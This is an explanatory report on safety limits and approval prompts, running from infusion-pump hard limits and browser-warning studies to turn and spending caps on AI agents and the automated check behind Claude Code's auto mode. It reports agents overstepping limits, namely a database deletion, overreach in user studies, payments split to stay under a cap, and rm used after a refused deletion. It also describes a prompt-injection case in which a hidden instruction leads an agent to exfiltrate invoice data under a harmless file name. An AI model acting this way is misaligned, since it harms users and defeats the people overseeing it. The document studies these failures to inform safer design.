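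*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions recorded at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. On average, clinicians overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of alerts that warn of a sudden large change in the rate. There were only 2.5 hard-limit alerts per 100 infusions, compared with about 31 for the other two types combined, but hard-limit alerts accounted for 68% of the cases in which an alert led clinicians to change the settings.

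The researchers work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer, though these numbers don't make its product look good. The 68% may overstate how well hard limits work. Souza and colleagues counted every hard-limit alert as a "good catch" because the clinician couldn't continue with the same settings, but their data couldn't show whether the original dose was wrong. Soft limits also had some effect, since clinicians changed the settings after 80,647 soft-limit alerts despite the many overrides.

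In one intensive care unit for newborns, hard limits on pumps stopped some doses that were certainly not intended. Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019) examined three years of the unit's pump records in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*. Nurses overrode 79% of the soft-maximum alerts. Many of the doses that triggered them were only 20% to 50% above the soft limit and well below the hard one. The hard limits stopped 160 attempts, some of them at many times the maximum dose, up to 29 times.

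Soft alerts also came in clusters. In one month, a single patient accounted for 827 alerts about two drugs, three-quarters of the unit's total. Nurses are unlikely to learn anything from an alert repeated that often, and habituation may lead them to dismiss the next patient's alerts too.

Some of the 160 stops interrupted nurses who were acting deliberately. Melton and colleagues reviewed 20 of the stops by hand and attributed five to *priming*, filling the tubing with the drug before treatment starts. Nurses had set the pump to two to four times the normal rate so that priming took 15 to 30 minutes instead of an hour, because some patients urgently needed the drug. The pump couldn't distinguish this from an overdose. A sample of 20 is too small to give a reliable rate, but it shows that not every hard stop prevented an error.

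A trial of prescribing software found more serious harm from a block. The software, used at two Philadelphia hospitals, raised an alert when a doctor prescribed warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make it dangerously strong. According to Penn Medicine, nearly 2,000 clinicians got either a "nearly hard stop" or the hospitals' existing procedure, which involved a pharmacist. Clinicians did not reorder the drug in 57.2% of cases after the nearly hard stop, compared with 13.5% under the existing procedure. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because treatment was delayed for four patients in the group with the stop.

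This safeguard blocked a combination of drugs, not a dose, but a dose limit can fail in the same way. The 57.2% measures what clinicians did, not how many patients avoided harm, so it can't be compared directly with the four delays. The board evidently thought the delays were serious enough to stop a safeguard that was working as designed.

A hard limit that is too strict can also lead people to work without any limit. Pumps have a basic mode in which the nurse enters everything by hand and the dose limits don't apply. In the newborn unit, nurses used it for about 13% of infusion starts, partly because the library lacked many of the fluids they needed. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, a review, describes a hospital system where departments outside intensive care bypassed the library 34% of the time. Some of the limits proved too restrictive, and the hospital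 changed them.

### Limits on an agent's turns

By default, frameworks for building agents commonly set a hard limit on how many rounds of work an agent can do. In OpenAI's kit, a *turn* is one call to the model plus any tool calls the model then requests. The JavaScript version of OpenAI's *Running agents* gives a default limit of 10 turns, after which the run ends with an error. PraisonAI, a smaller framework, also has a default limit of 10 rounds. LangGraph, which arranges an agent's work as a graph of connected steps, has a default limit on the number of steps. A developer can raise any of these limits with a single setting.

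Iteration caps mainly protect against loops, in which an agent keeps calling tools without getting closer to an answer. Narrative's *Max Iterations Exceeded*, a help page for an error in the company's agent service, describes the cap as both a safeguard against such loops and a limit on cost.

A turn limit is a crude cap on cost, because a turn in which the model reads a long document costs far more than one in which it reads a sentence. It is an even cruder protection against harmful actions. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database needed only one call. A limit of 10 turns stops the owner's agent after the tenth client if it sends its 60 emails one per turn, but has no effect if it requests all 60 in a single turn.

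Ten turns is also very few for current agents. A coding session can run to hundreds of turns, so a coding agent built with one of these kits and left at the default will stop near the start of most jobs. At least the developer will notice the cap early. A default of 300 might interrupt only one job in fifty, probably a long and valuable one, after the developer has forgotten the limit exists.

*GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, from LangChain, the company that makes LangGraph, says that reaching the limit often means the program is stuck in a loop, but that "complex graphs may hit the default limit naturally". It advises developers who weren't expecting many steps to look for a loop, and gives an example with the limit raised to 1,000.

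In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer called nirgi asked on LangChain's forum how to stop an agent just before it reached the limit. As far as nirgi could tell, when the agent hit the limit, the program got an error and none of the work produced so far. Nirgi also didn't know whether the limit counted model calls, steps in the graph or something else, and developers can hardly choose a sensible limit without knowing its unit. The reply was that it counts "supersteps", the rounds in which LangGraph runs the graph.

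### Choosing a spending cap

A cap on money is easier to reason about. Suppose a developer has the records of 1,000 runs of an agent, all made without a cap. (The figures are invented.) In 995 of them the agent did useful work, at these costs:

| Cost of a useful run | Runs |
|---|---|
| Up to $1 | 700 |
| $1 to $2 | 180 |
| $2 to $5 | 80 |
| $5 to $10 | 25 |
| $10 to $20 | 8 |
| $20 to $50 | 2 |

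In the other five runs, the agent got stuck in a loop and spent $200 before somebody noticed, a loss of $1,000 in total.

With a cap, each loop costs only the amount of the cap, but the cap also interrupts every useful run that would have cost more. If the interrupted work is lost and the user has to start again with a higher limit, she loses the money spent up to the cap plus $10 worth of her time. If the cap is *c* dollars and it interrupts *n* useful runs, the five loops cost 5*c* and the interruptions cost *n*(*c* + 10).

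| Cap | Loss prevented | Useful runs interrupted | Cost of interruptions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $995 | 295 | $3,245 | −$2,250 |
| $2 | $990 | 115 | $1,380 | −$390 |
| $5 | $975 | 35 | $525 | $450 |
| $10 | $950 | 10 | $200 | $750 |
| $20 | $900 | 2 | $60 | $840 |
| $50 | $750 | 0 | $0 | $750 |

The best of these caps is $20. Lowering it to $10 would prevent another $50 of loss but add $140 in interruption costs. The $2 cap prevents almost all the damage from loops, but users would be better off with no cap than with one that low.

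The size of the uncapped loss does not affect which cap is best. If each loop cost $2,000 instead of $200, every cap in the table would prevent $9,000 more in losses, and $20 would still be the best cap. A larger loss makes having a cap more important but does not justify a tighter one. The number of loops does affect the choice. With 25 loops instead of five, the best cap in the table would be $10.

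The developer can also reduce the loss from each interruption. Suppose the harness pauses at the cap, keeps the work and asks the user whether to continue, and answering takes $1 worth of her attention. If she always answers correctly, the net benefit rises to $940 for a cap of either $5 or $10, compared with $898 for $20. A tighter cap now makes sense because a false alarm no longer destroys her work.

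However, this turns the cap into a soft limit, and the user may not always answer correctly. A $2 soft limit would pause 120 of the 1,000 runs, 115 of them useful. She would be right to click "continue" 96% of the time, about as often as clinicians overrode the pump alerts, and she could easily click it for the five loops too. A $10 soft limit would pause only 15 runs, five of them loops. The developer could also add a hard limit of $50. It would interrupt none of the useful runs in the records, and a loop would cost at most $50 even if she clicked through every warning.

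A developer may not be able to tell from its records which expensive runs were loops and which were difficult jobs, and a new product has no records. A $50 run may be ordinary for a firm that pays an agent to work through thousands of contracts, while a student might be upset to lose $10. Costs will also change as people give agents longer jobs, so a cap that interrupted two runs in 1,000 last year may interrupt 50 now. The newborn unit had a team that reviewed its pump libraries every month, and the hospital updated them four or five times a year.

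### When an agent reaches its limit

A cap that stops an agent without a clear message can do more harm than the spending it prevents. One example happened at Citigroup in May 2018, four years before the $444 billion order. According to the PRA, a client wanted to move a large holding of one company's shares from another bank. Citigroup was to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price, so that the two orders cancelled out. The stock exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit for a single order.

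Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it into two smaller orders and got the first, for 2 million shares, into the closing auction. They noticed only after the auction that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The monitoring software showed alerts one after another, without ranking them by size or linking the two halves of the deal. The purchase pushed up the closing price with no sale to balance it, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

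The client wanted both orders, and nobody had made a typing error this time. The loss came from carrying out part of one order and none of the other. Agents' tasks often have parts that depend on each other like this. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's old subscription and then reach its spending limit before buying the new one.

A useful message therefore has to tell the user how much the agent did before it reached the limit. In the Python version of OpenAI's *Running agents*, a developer can replace the error with a message to the user. The sample text is, "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request." This is accurate and much better than an error that the developer's program might catch and never report. But a user who asked for 60 emails won't know whether the agent sent none of them or 59. If she narrows the request and tries again, some clients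 may get the email twice.

The sample code also keeps the message out of the conversation history, so on the next request the model may have no record that the previous run ended at a cap. The developer can change this with one setting. For the owner's emails, a better message would be, "I emailed the first 50 clients, then stopped at the limit of 50 emails an hour. These ten clients still need their email. I can send the rest after 3 p.m." The message should also go into the log, so the developer can count how often the cap interrupts work that people wanted. The developer needs that count to fill in the table above.

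An agent that knows the limit can work around it. Citigroup's staff legitimately split the rejected purchase into parts that were each under €20 million. An agent that learns it can't pay more than $500 at once may likewise pay a $900 invoice in two parts, perhaps without intending to evade a safeguard. Hiding the limit would make the agent's reports less accurate and probably wouldn't prevent this, since the agent could find the threshold by trying smaller amounts. A cap on the total paid to each recipient would count both parts.

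## What studies of computer warnings found about confirmation dialogs

Soft limits and confirmation prompts protect only people who read the warning and act on it. Most research on how people respond to such warnings comes from studies of web browsers, where the user decides whether to continue to a site that may be dangerous.

### Slips, mistakes and undo

The psychologist Donald Norman distinguishes two kinds of human error. In a *slip*, a person does something she didn't intend, such as clicking "delete" when she meant to click "rename". In a *mistake*, she does what she intended, but the intention was wrong, as when she deletes a folder because she falsely believes it holds only duplicates.

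If a user deletes a folder because she wrongly believes its files are duplicates, a dialog that asks "Are you sure you want to delete this folder?" won't correct her mistake. It gives her no reason to doubt that belief, so she clicks "yes". Norman pointed out that people in this position confirm the action, not the object it applies to, so they may readily agree to delete the wrong file.

A confirmation dialog should help catch slips, because the word "delete" will surprise someone who meant to rename a folder, but only if they read it. People who delete files every day give the same answer each time, and clicking "yes" soon becomes an automatic part of deleting a file. The interface designer Jef Raskin argued in *The Humane Interface* (2000) that a confirmation step becomes useless once it always gets the same answer. A Citigroup trader clicked past a list of 711 warnings after making the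 kind of slip that such a list should catch.

In 2007 Raskin's son Aza, also a designer, argued that designers should never use a warning when they mean undo. Undo lets people decide after seeing the result, when both slips and mistakes are easier to notice. People who meant to delete something also don't have to answer a question.

The rule doesn't help where no undo exists, as with most payments and sent emails. An undo can also expire before anyone finds the error. Browser designers face the same problem, because nobody can take back a password typed into a fake website. They have had to rely on warnings or on blocking the site.

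### Browser warnings in the laboratory

*Phishing* is the use of fake messages and websites to collect passwords and other personal information. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, tested phishing warnings on 60 people who thought the study was about online shopping. The participants bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards. When they then checked their email, they found a message from the researchers, posing as the shop, saying the order would be cancelled unless they followed a link. The link led to a fake login page.

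Nine of the ten people who saw no warning entered their details, and so did nine of the ten who saw a *passive* warning in Internet Explorer. The passive warning was a small pop-up that left the page usable and offered no choices. It could take five seconds to appear, and people who were already typing dismissed it by accident.

An *active* warning interrupts users and makes them choose whether to continue. Nine of the 20 people shown Internet Explorer's active warning still entered their details, while none of the 20 shown Firefox's did. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Internet Explorer used a similar design for a more common and less serious problem, and one participant said, "Oh, I always ignore those". The groups were small, and people used the browser they already had, so other differences between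 the groups may have contributed to the result.

The active warnings also protected people who didn't understand them. Only 13 of the 20 Firefox users read a whole warning. Two Internet Explorer users closed the warning unread, clicked the link again, repeated this four or five times and concluded that the shops' websites were broken. Egelman and colleagues call this "failing safely" because someone who closes the warning without reading it stays off the dangerous page. Among the people who heeded a warning and left, 32% thought that their orders would now be cancelled. They still wrongly believed that the email was real, but the block had kept them from acting on it.

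Results were worse for certificate warnings. A website proves its identity to the browser with a *certificate*, and the browser warns the user if it can't verify that identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has just let the certificate expire or set it up wrongly. Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*, had 100 people look up information on websites that triggered these warnings. On their bank's site, 90% of participants continued past the warning in Firefox 2 and in Internet Explorer 7, and 55% did so in Firefox 3. On a university library's site, where they had less to lose, 95% continued in Firefox 2, 100% in Internet Explorer 7 and 60% in Firefox 3.

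Sunshine and colleagues also designed two new warnings. These worked better, but too many people still continued past them. The researchers suggested that browsers block unsafe connections outright and stop warning about harmless ones.

### What 25 million real warnings showed

Laboratory results like these gave security experts the impression that people ignore warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) checked this against ordinary browsing, using records of what happened after 25.4 million Firefox and Chrome warnings from users who had agreed to share their data.

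| Type of warning | Continued past it in Firefox | Continued past it in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. Browser makers had improved their designs since the earlier studies, but the laboratory had also made people in those studies less careful. When another team repeated the experiment by Sunshine and colleagues, 46% of the participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In a third study, 53% of all participants continued past a certificate warning on a bank's site, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

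The false belief that nearly everyone ignores warnings persists. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, write that users "click through 90%+ of SSL [certificate] warnings without reading them". Laboratory research produced such figures for two old browsers, but the field data don't support them and can't show whether anyone read the text.

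A high click-through rate doesn't necessarily mean that people chose badly. Google's list of malicious and phishing sites, which both browsers used, was almost always accurate, so nearly everyone who continued past those warnings was taking a real risk. But someone who continues to a familiar site with a misconfigured certificate may be right to do so. A certificate warning that stopped everyone would also block many harmless visits.

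Chrome users continued past 70% of certificate warnings and Firefox users past 33%, a gap with several possible causes. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that this mattered much. Chrome's malware warnings required two clicks and Firefox's one, yet Chrome users continued more often. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks past a certificate warning, 84% also made the third. Once people decide to continue, another click probably doesn't make them reconsider.

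Firefox also remembered the user's answer by default, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose somebody leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times despite its warning. In Firefox she sees two warnings and continues past one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome she sees ten and continues past nine, or 90%, although she made the same two decisions. This way of counting may explain part of the gap, but part may be real if Chrome's repeated warnings taught people to stop reading them.

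Chrome also blocked some important sites, such as PayPal, without letting the user continue. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 percentage points of the gap, because people would probably have been careful on those sites anyway. The warnings' appearance probably contributed too. Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to visually steer people towards the safe choice, and the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

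### How attention falls

Nearly half of the people who continued past Chrome's certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds. People continued fastest and most often past the most common kind of error. This is consistent with habituation, though a rarer error may also have alarmed people because it appeared on a site that had worked before.

*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used brain scans to study how people respond to repeated warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further repetition. It fell less for *polymorphic* warnings, which change their appearance.

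*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, combined brain scans with a test of behaviour, because less brain activity doesn't prove that someone will make a worse decision. For the scans, 15 people looked at warnings and other images on five consecutive days. Their attention fell within each day and partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent a decline over the week.

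For the other test, 102 students used what looked like an independent app store on their own phones for three weeks, installing and rating three apps each weekday as required. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as permission to delete their photos, and had quizzed them on those four permissions.

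At the start, the students refused 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same design refused 55%, and those who saw changing designs refused 76%. The changes included colours, symbols and animations.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, and over a third of these concerned forbidden apps, so the decline occurred without a large number of warnings or a long run of false alarms. Some students may have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app. But this was equally true in both groups, so it is unlikely to explain why changing the design helped.

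### Making people look

A designer can also force people to look at the important part of a dialog. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) paid 872 people to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. At first people could only answer "yes", and a text field showed how many dialogs they had answered. Halfway through, the field changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early.

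With an ordinary dialog, 14% of people followed the instruction the first time it appeared, and 61% never did. Yellow text on a black background made almost no difference. The effective designs temporarily disabled the "yes" button. Some made people wait while an animation drew attention to the text, and others made them drag the mouse across the text or type it out. With these designs, between 44% and 74% of people followed the instruction the first time, and typing worked best.

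In a follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues varied the number of repetitions. With an ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to a third. It also weakened some designs that only delayed the answer. Two designs that made people interact with the text kept their effect.

Crane complained that Railway's API had no "type DELETE to confirm" step, but a person can learn to type "DELETE" without thinking because the word is the same every time. In the experiment, people had to type the text that varied. A dialog that asks for the volume's name is closer to the experiment, because the user has to look at which volume she is about to lose.

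These designs delay everyone, including people who are in no danger. Participants typically took 37 seconds the first time they had to drag the mouse across the text, and under five with practice. A longer delay isn't necessarily better. In another of the 2013 experiments, a game asked for access to files on the user's computer. When the researchers added five seconds to the delay, people granted fewer dangerous requests, but the number of harmless requests they granted fell just as much.

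### When the deciding fact is missing

Users who read an entire confirmation dialog will still approve a mistake if the dialog leaves out the fact that would reveal it. The risk is greater with agents, which may have taken a dozen actions since the user last looked.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks the user for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so the user believes the file contains only totals and approves.

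The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed each person one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
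| The same facts, plus a sentence on their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For the auditor's file, the last prompt showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice data, and the user had to compare this with her instruction herself. The advantage over the plain log was 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but this could be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The short description was clearly the weakest prompt.

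The fuller prompt also has drawbacks, and how much they matter depends on how often an agent asks for something unsafe. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them unsafe. At the rates in the table, the fuller prompt (the last one listed) would stop about three more of the ten than the short description would. But users would also refuse about 58 more harmless requests and spend nearly five more hours answering. This is only a rough estimate, because people who expect most requests to be safe will behave differently from volunteers who faced an unsafe one half the time. Still, it suggests keeping the fuller prompt for actions that could do serious harm.

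### Which findings apply to agents

People almost certainly habituate to an agent's requests too. They habituated to phishing warnings, app permissions and an artificial dialog, and in the app store study fewer than five warnings a day were enough. Wang and colleagues note that a single coding task can produce dozens of approval prompts. It is less certain that changing the design of the prompts would improve decisions at that rate. In the scans by Vance and colleagues, people saw changing warnings 80 times a day for five days and habituated to them less than to fixed ones, but the scans measured attention, not decisions. The app store study measured decisions, but with only a few warnings a day.

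The problem with Internet Explorer's phishing warning should also apply to agents. If an agent uses the same dialog box to ask about deleting a customer database as it does to ask about reading a file, the user's habit of approving file reads will affect how she answers the deletion request. Adding another "are you sure?" probably won't solve this, because extra clicks didn't deter browser users. A serious request should look different from a routine one and show what the user could lose.

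The low click-through rates for phishing and malware warnings may not carry over to agents' confirmation dialogs. Those warnings were rare for most people and almost always right, whereas an agent's requests are mostly harmless, which makes them more like certificate warnings. Users also have more reason to trust an agent's request, because it concerns a job they gave the agent rather than a stranger's website.

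Users also need something useful to do after they refuse. People who left the fake shop could go to the real one, and a Firefox user in the study by Egelman and colleagues decided to do that. If refusing an agent's request means abandoning the job, the user has a strong reason to approve it. A prompt could offer to move files to the trash instead of deleting them, or to save an email as a draft instead of sending it. None of these experiments isolated the effect of offering an alternative, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

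Browser warnings can fail safely because a page that the user closes stays closed. But when a user refuses to let an agent delete a file, the agent can look for another way to delete it, such as running `rm`. For the agent's prompt to fail safely, the refusal has to block every way the agent could delete the file.

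## Asking users to approve each agent action, and the automated check that replaced it

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default required users to approve every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls this a safe default, but one that kept users from starting a large task and walking away. The value of these approval prompts depended on how users answered them.

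Users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take an action, according to Anthropic. When the agent instead presented a plan, a written outline of the work it proposed to do, users rejected it 39% of the time.

If 97 of every 100 commands were harmless, a user who studied each one would also approve 97%, so the figure doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. Approving a plan also differs from approving a command. According to Anthropic's documentation, the option for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user tell Claude what to change, so many of the rejections were presumably about design rather than safety. The rejections do show that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them. A plan comes in ordinary language before the work starts, whereas a request to run a command interrupts the user in the middle of something else.

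The settings that people changed are better evidence that they were tired of the prompts. An *allow rule* tells Claude Code to run a certain kind of command without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any Python program and is nearly as broad. (It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Broad rules belonged to almost half of users in the first case and to about a quarter in the second.)

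About 62% of users had at some point either used the mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode without prompts. The cautious default led many people to work with much less protection than its designers intended.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic tested people's attention directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of the automated check it was about to make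 the default.

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed. The testers and the check therefore both stopped 137 of the commands.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
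| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

So 110 dangerous commands, about one in ten, got past both. Willison agreed that a check is better than constant prompts but pointed out that this one still missed 11%. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

Using both protections together would have stopped 943 commands in this experiment, compared with 937 for the check alone, and users would still have had to answer every prompt. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have refused about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the check's, so the commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

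Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. Habituation to an agent's requests, or *approval fatigue*, would produce this pattern, but it can't explain why roughly 83% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command near the start.

A likelier reason is that they had nothing to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. People in earlier laboratory studies of browser warnings also took risks because they felt safe. Programmers working on their own machines would probably refuse more than 13.6%, but we can't tell from this experiment how many more. The vendor also ran the study on its own product and published it to explain a decision it had made.

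### Harmless actions that the check blocks

The experiment has a more basic gap, because it counted only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

In a test that Anthropic published in March, engineers ran the automated check on 10,000 real tool calls from the company's employees, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also let through 17% of 52 real cases of dangerous overreach.

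Those 52 cases are few, but they are closer to what users face than planted commands are. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed set of changes, the check treated the request as permission for a *force-push*, which overwrites a project's shared history.

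Anthropic has changed the check since March, so both rates may have moved. The 0.4% may also be too low for other companies. By default, the check trusts only the project folder and the online copies linked to it, and Anthropic's configuration guide lists blocked uploads to a company's own repositories among the most common false alarms. An administrator can prevent these by describing the company's systems in the settings.

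*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that a team at the software company Gusto found at least one block in roughly 10% of its session records. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, takes this as evidence that the check is "doing real work". It may be, but mistaken blocks alone could produce the same figure. A check that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls would block at least one call in about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless calls each.

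Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. The users had agreed to share their data. Anthropic had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

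This comparison is more realistic than the experiment because people had their own work at stake, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept the prompts may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in one mode, the percentages would differ even if both modes were equally safe.

### How the check decides

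Auto mode is a protective default in which a second AI model stops risky actions, but many actions never reach that model. File reads run immediately because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, on the reasoning that the user can review them later through version control. The second model checks shell commands, calls to outside services and changes elsewhere on the disk.

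In the March design, the checking model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. Alone, it wrongly stopped 8.5% of the employees' harmless calls. A second stage reasons about the flagged calls, which cut that rate to 0.4%. But it also released some calls that the first stage had rightly stopped, and the share of overreaching calls that the check missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

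The user can't clear some blocks by asking. If the agent tries to send confidential code or passwords to an outside destination, she can only proceed by leaving auto mode or running the command herself. She can clear most other blocks by describing the exact action in her message, so a force-push needs a request like "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo".

The automated check handles literal requests much better than a trash bin can, because it has access to the user's own words. It still delays a user who words a request loosely but does want the action, because she has to repeat the request more precisely. This is a small burden if she is at her desk but a large one if she has left the agent to work overnight.

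When the check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. If blocks accumulate, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the check gives no verdict, for instance because it times out, Claude Code refuses the action. The user can open a list of recent refusals and mark one for another try.

The list partly answers an objection from Wang and colleagues, who argued in May 2026 that users can't judge how far to trust an invisible check, or find out why it blocked something they wanted. Showing a refusal with its reason helps users understand why an action was blocked. It helps less with judging how far to trust the check, because the list includes the actions the check stopped but not the dangerous ones it wrongly allowed.

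Auto mode also suspends some of the user's own permission rules. While it is on, Claude Code ignores allow rules as broad as `Bash(python:*)`, because they would let the commands that could do the most damage skip the check. Narrow allow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, still apply, as do rules that forbid an action or require a prompt. Claude Code doesn't change the settings file, and the broad rules apply again in any other mode.

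This is probably a fair reading of what most users wanted, since they wrote the rule to stop the prompts, and auto mode stops the prompts without it. A minority meant exactly what they wrote, perhaps because the agent runs on a spare machine that holds nothing of value. For them, the product overrides a written instruction, and they may find out only when auto mode blocks a command that had always worked.

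### Who got the new default, and how they learned of it

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March and to all users on 10 July. On 7 August it announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode a week later. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on 14 August that the change had taken effect. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with manual approval.

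Users who had never chosen a mode got a notice the first time a session started in auto mode. In a terminal, the notice appeared once at the top of the session, while in the code editor VS Code it stayed on the new-conversation screen until the user dismissed it. Users who had chosen a different mode kept it, and Claude Code asked those on the Pro, Max and Team plans once whether they wanted to switch.

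The change therefore mostly affected people who had kept the old default. Users who had set their sessions to start without prompts, through a command or a setting, saw a question at most, because their choice takes priority over the built-in default. Users who had been reading every request carefully lost the prompts unless they acted on the notice. In March, Anthropic described the check as "arguably a regression" for people who review every action with care, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

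These users got a notice, but Michael and Roesner found a less open arrangement in Claude's chat app when they examined it in May and June. With a tool set to "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking, and the technical record of the call marked approval as not required. The other two settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user could prevent this only by blocking the tool. An unsent draft does little harm, but someone who has chosen "Needs approval" will reasonably expect Claude to ask. OpenAI's Codex had a similar reviewer that users could explicitly switch on, and it was off by default.

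### Letting users write the rules in advance

If users answer too many approval requests badly and an automated check may misread what they want, they could instead decide beforehand what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

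The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and left the participant to decide on the rest. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Overreach blocked | Questions per person | Total time per person |
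|---|---|---|---|
| The user, case by case | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| A model, which asked when unsure | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| The user's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The rules blocked the least overreach, though after correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from case-by-case approval was statistically significant. They failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the approval questions still came up during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when the agent asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

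The clearest case is private information, where every action was overreach. Choosing "never" would have blocked all of it with no downside for the user. Ten of the 35 people chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". But they didn't know which requests were coming, and in ordinary life an agent sometimes needs to read a bank statement.

People who had written rules also approved more of the overreach they saw (66.8%) than people in the first group (40.3%) or the second (46.1%). Yan's experiment doesn't show why, because the rule-writers saw only the actions that their rules had sent back to them, and the three designs differed in several other ways. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much overreach a protection stops.

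The second group did not test auto mode, although its setup and auto mode both use a model. Yan's model flagged all seven overreach actions for participants to review, and they approved nearly half of them. If the model had blocked every action it flagged, as Claude Code's check does at first, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 actions that the tasks required.

Some of the approved overreach was harmless. All 31 people in the third group who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight did so, as did more than 80% in the other groups. They hadn't asked for the call, but they evidently didn't mind it. Yan counts any action the task didn't call for as overreach, which is a stricter test than whether the user would object.

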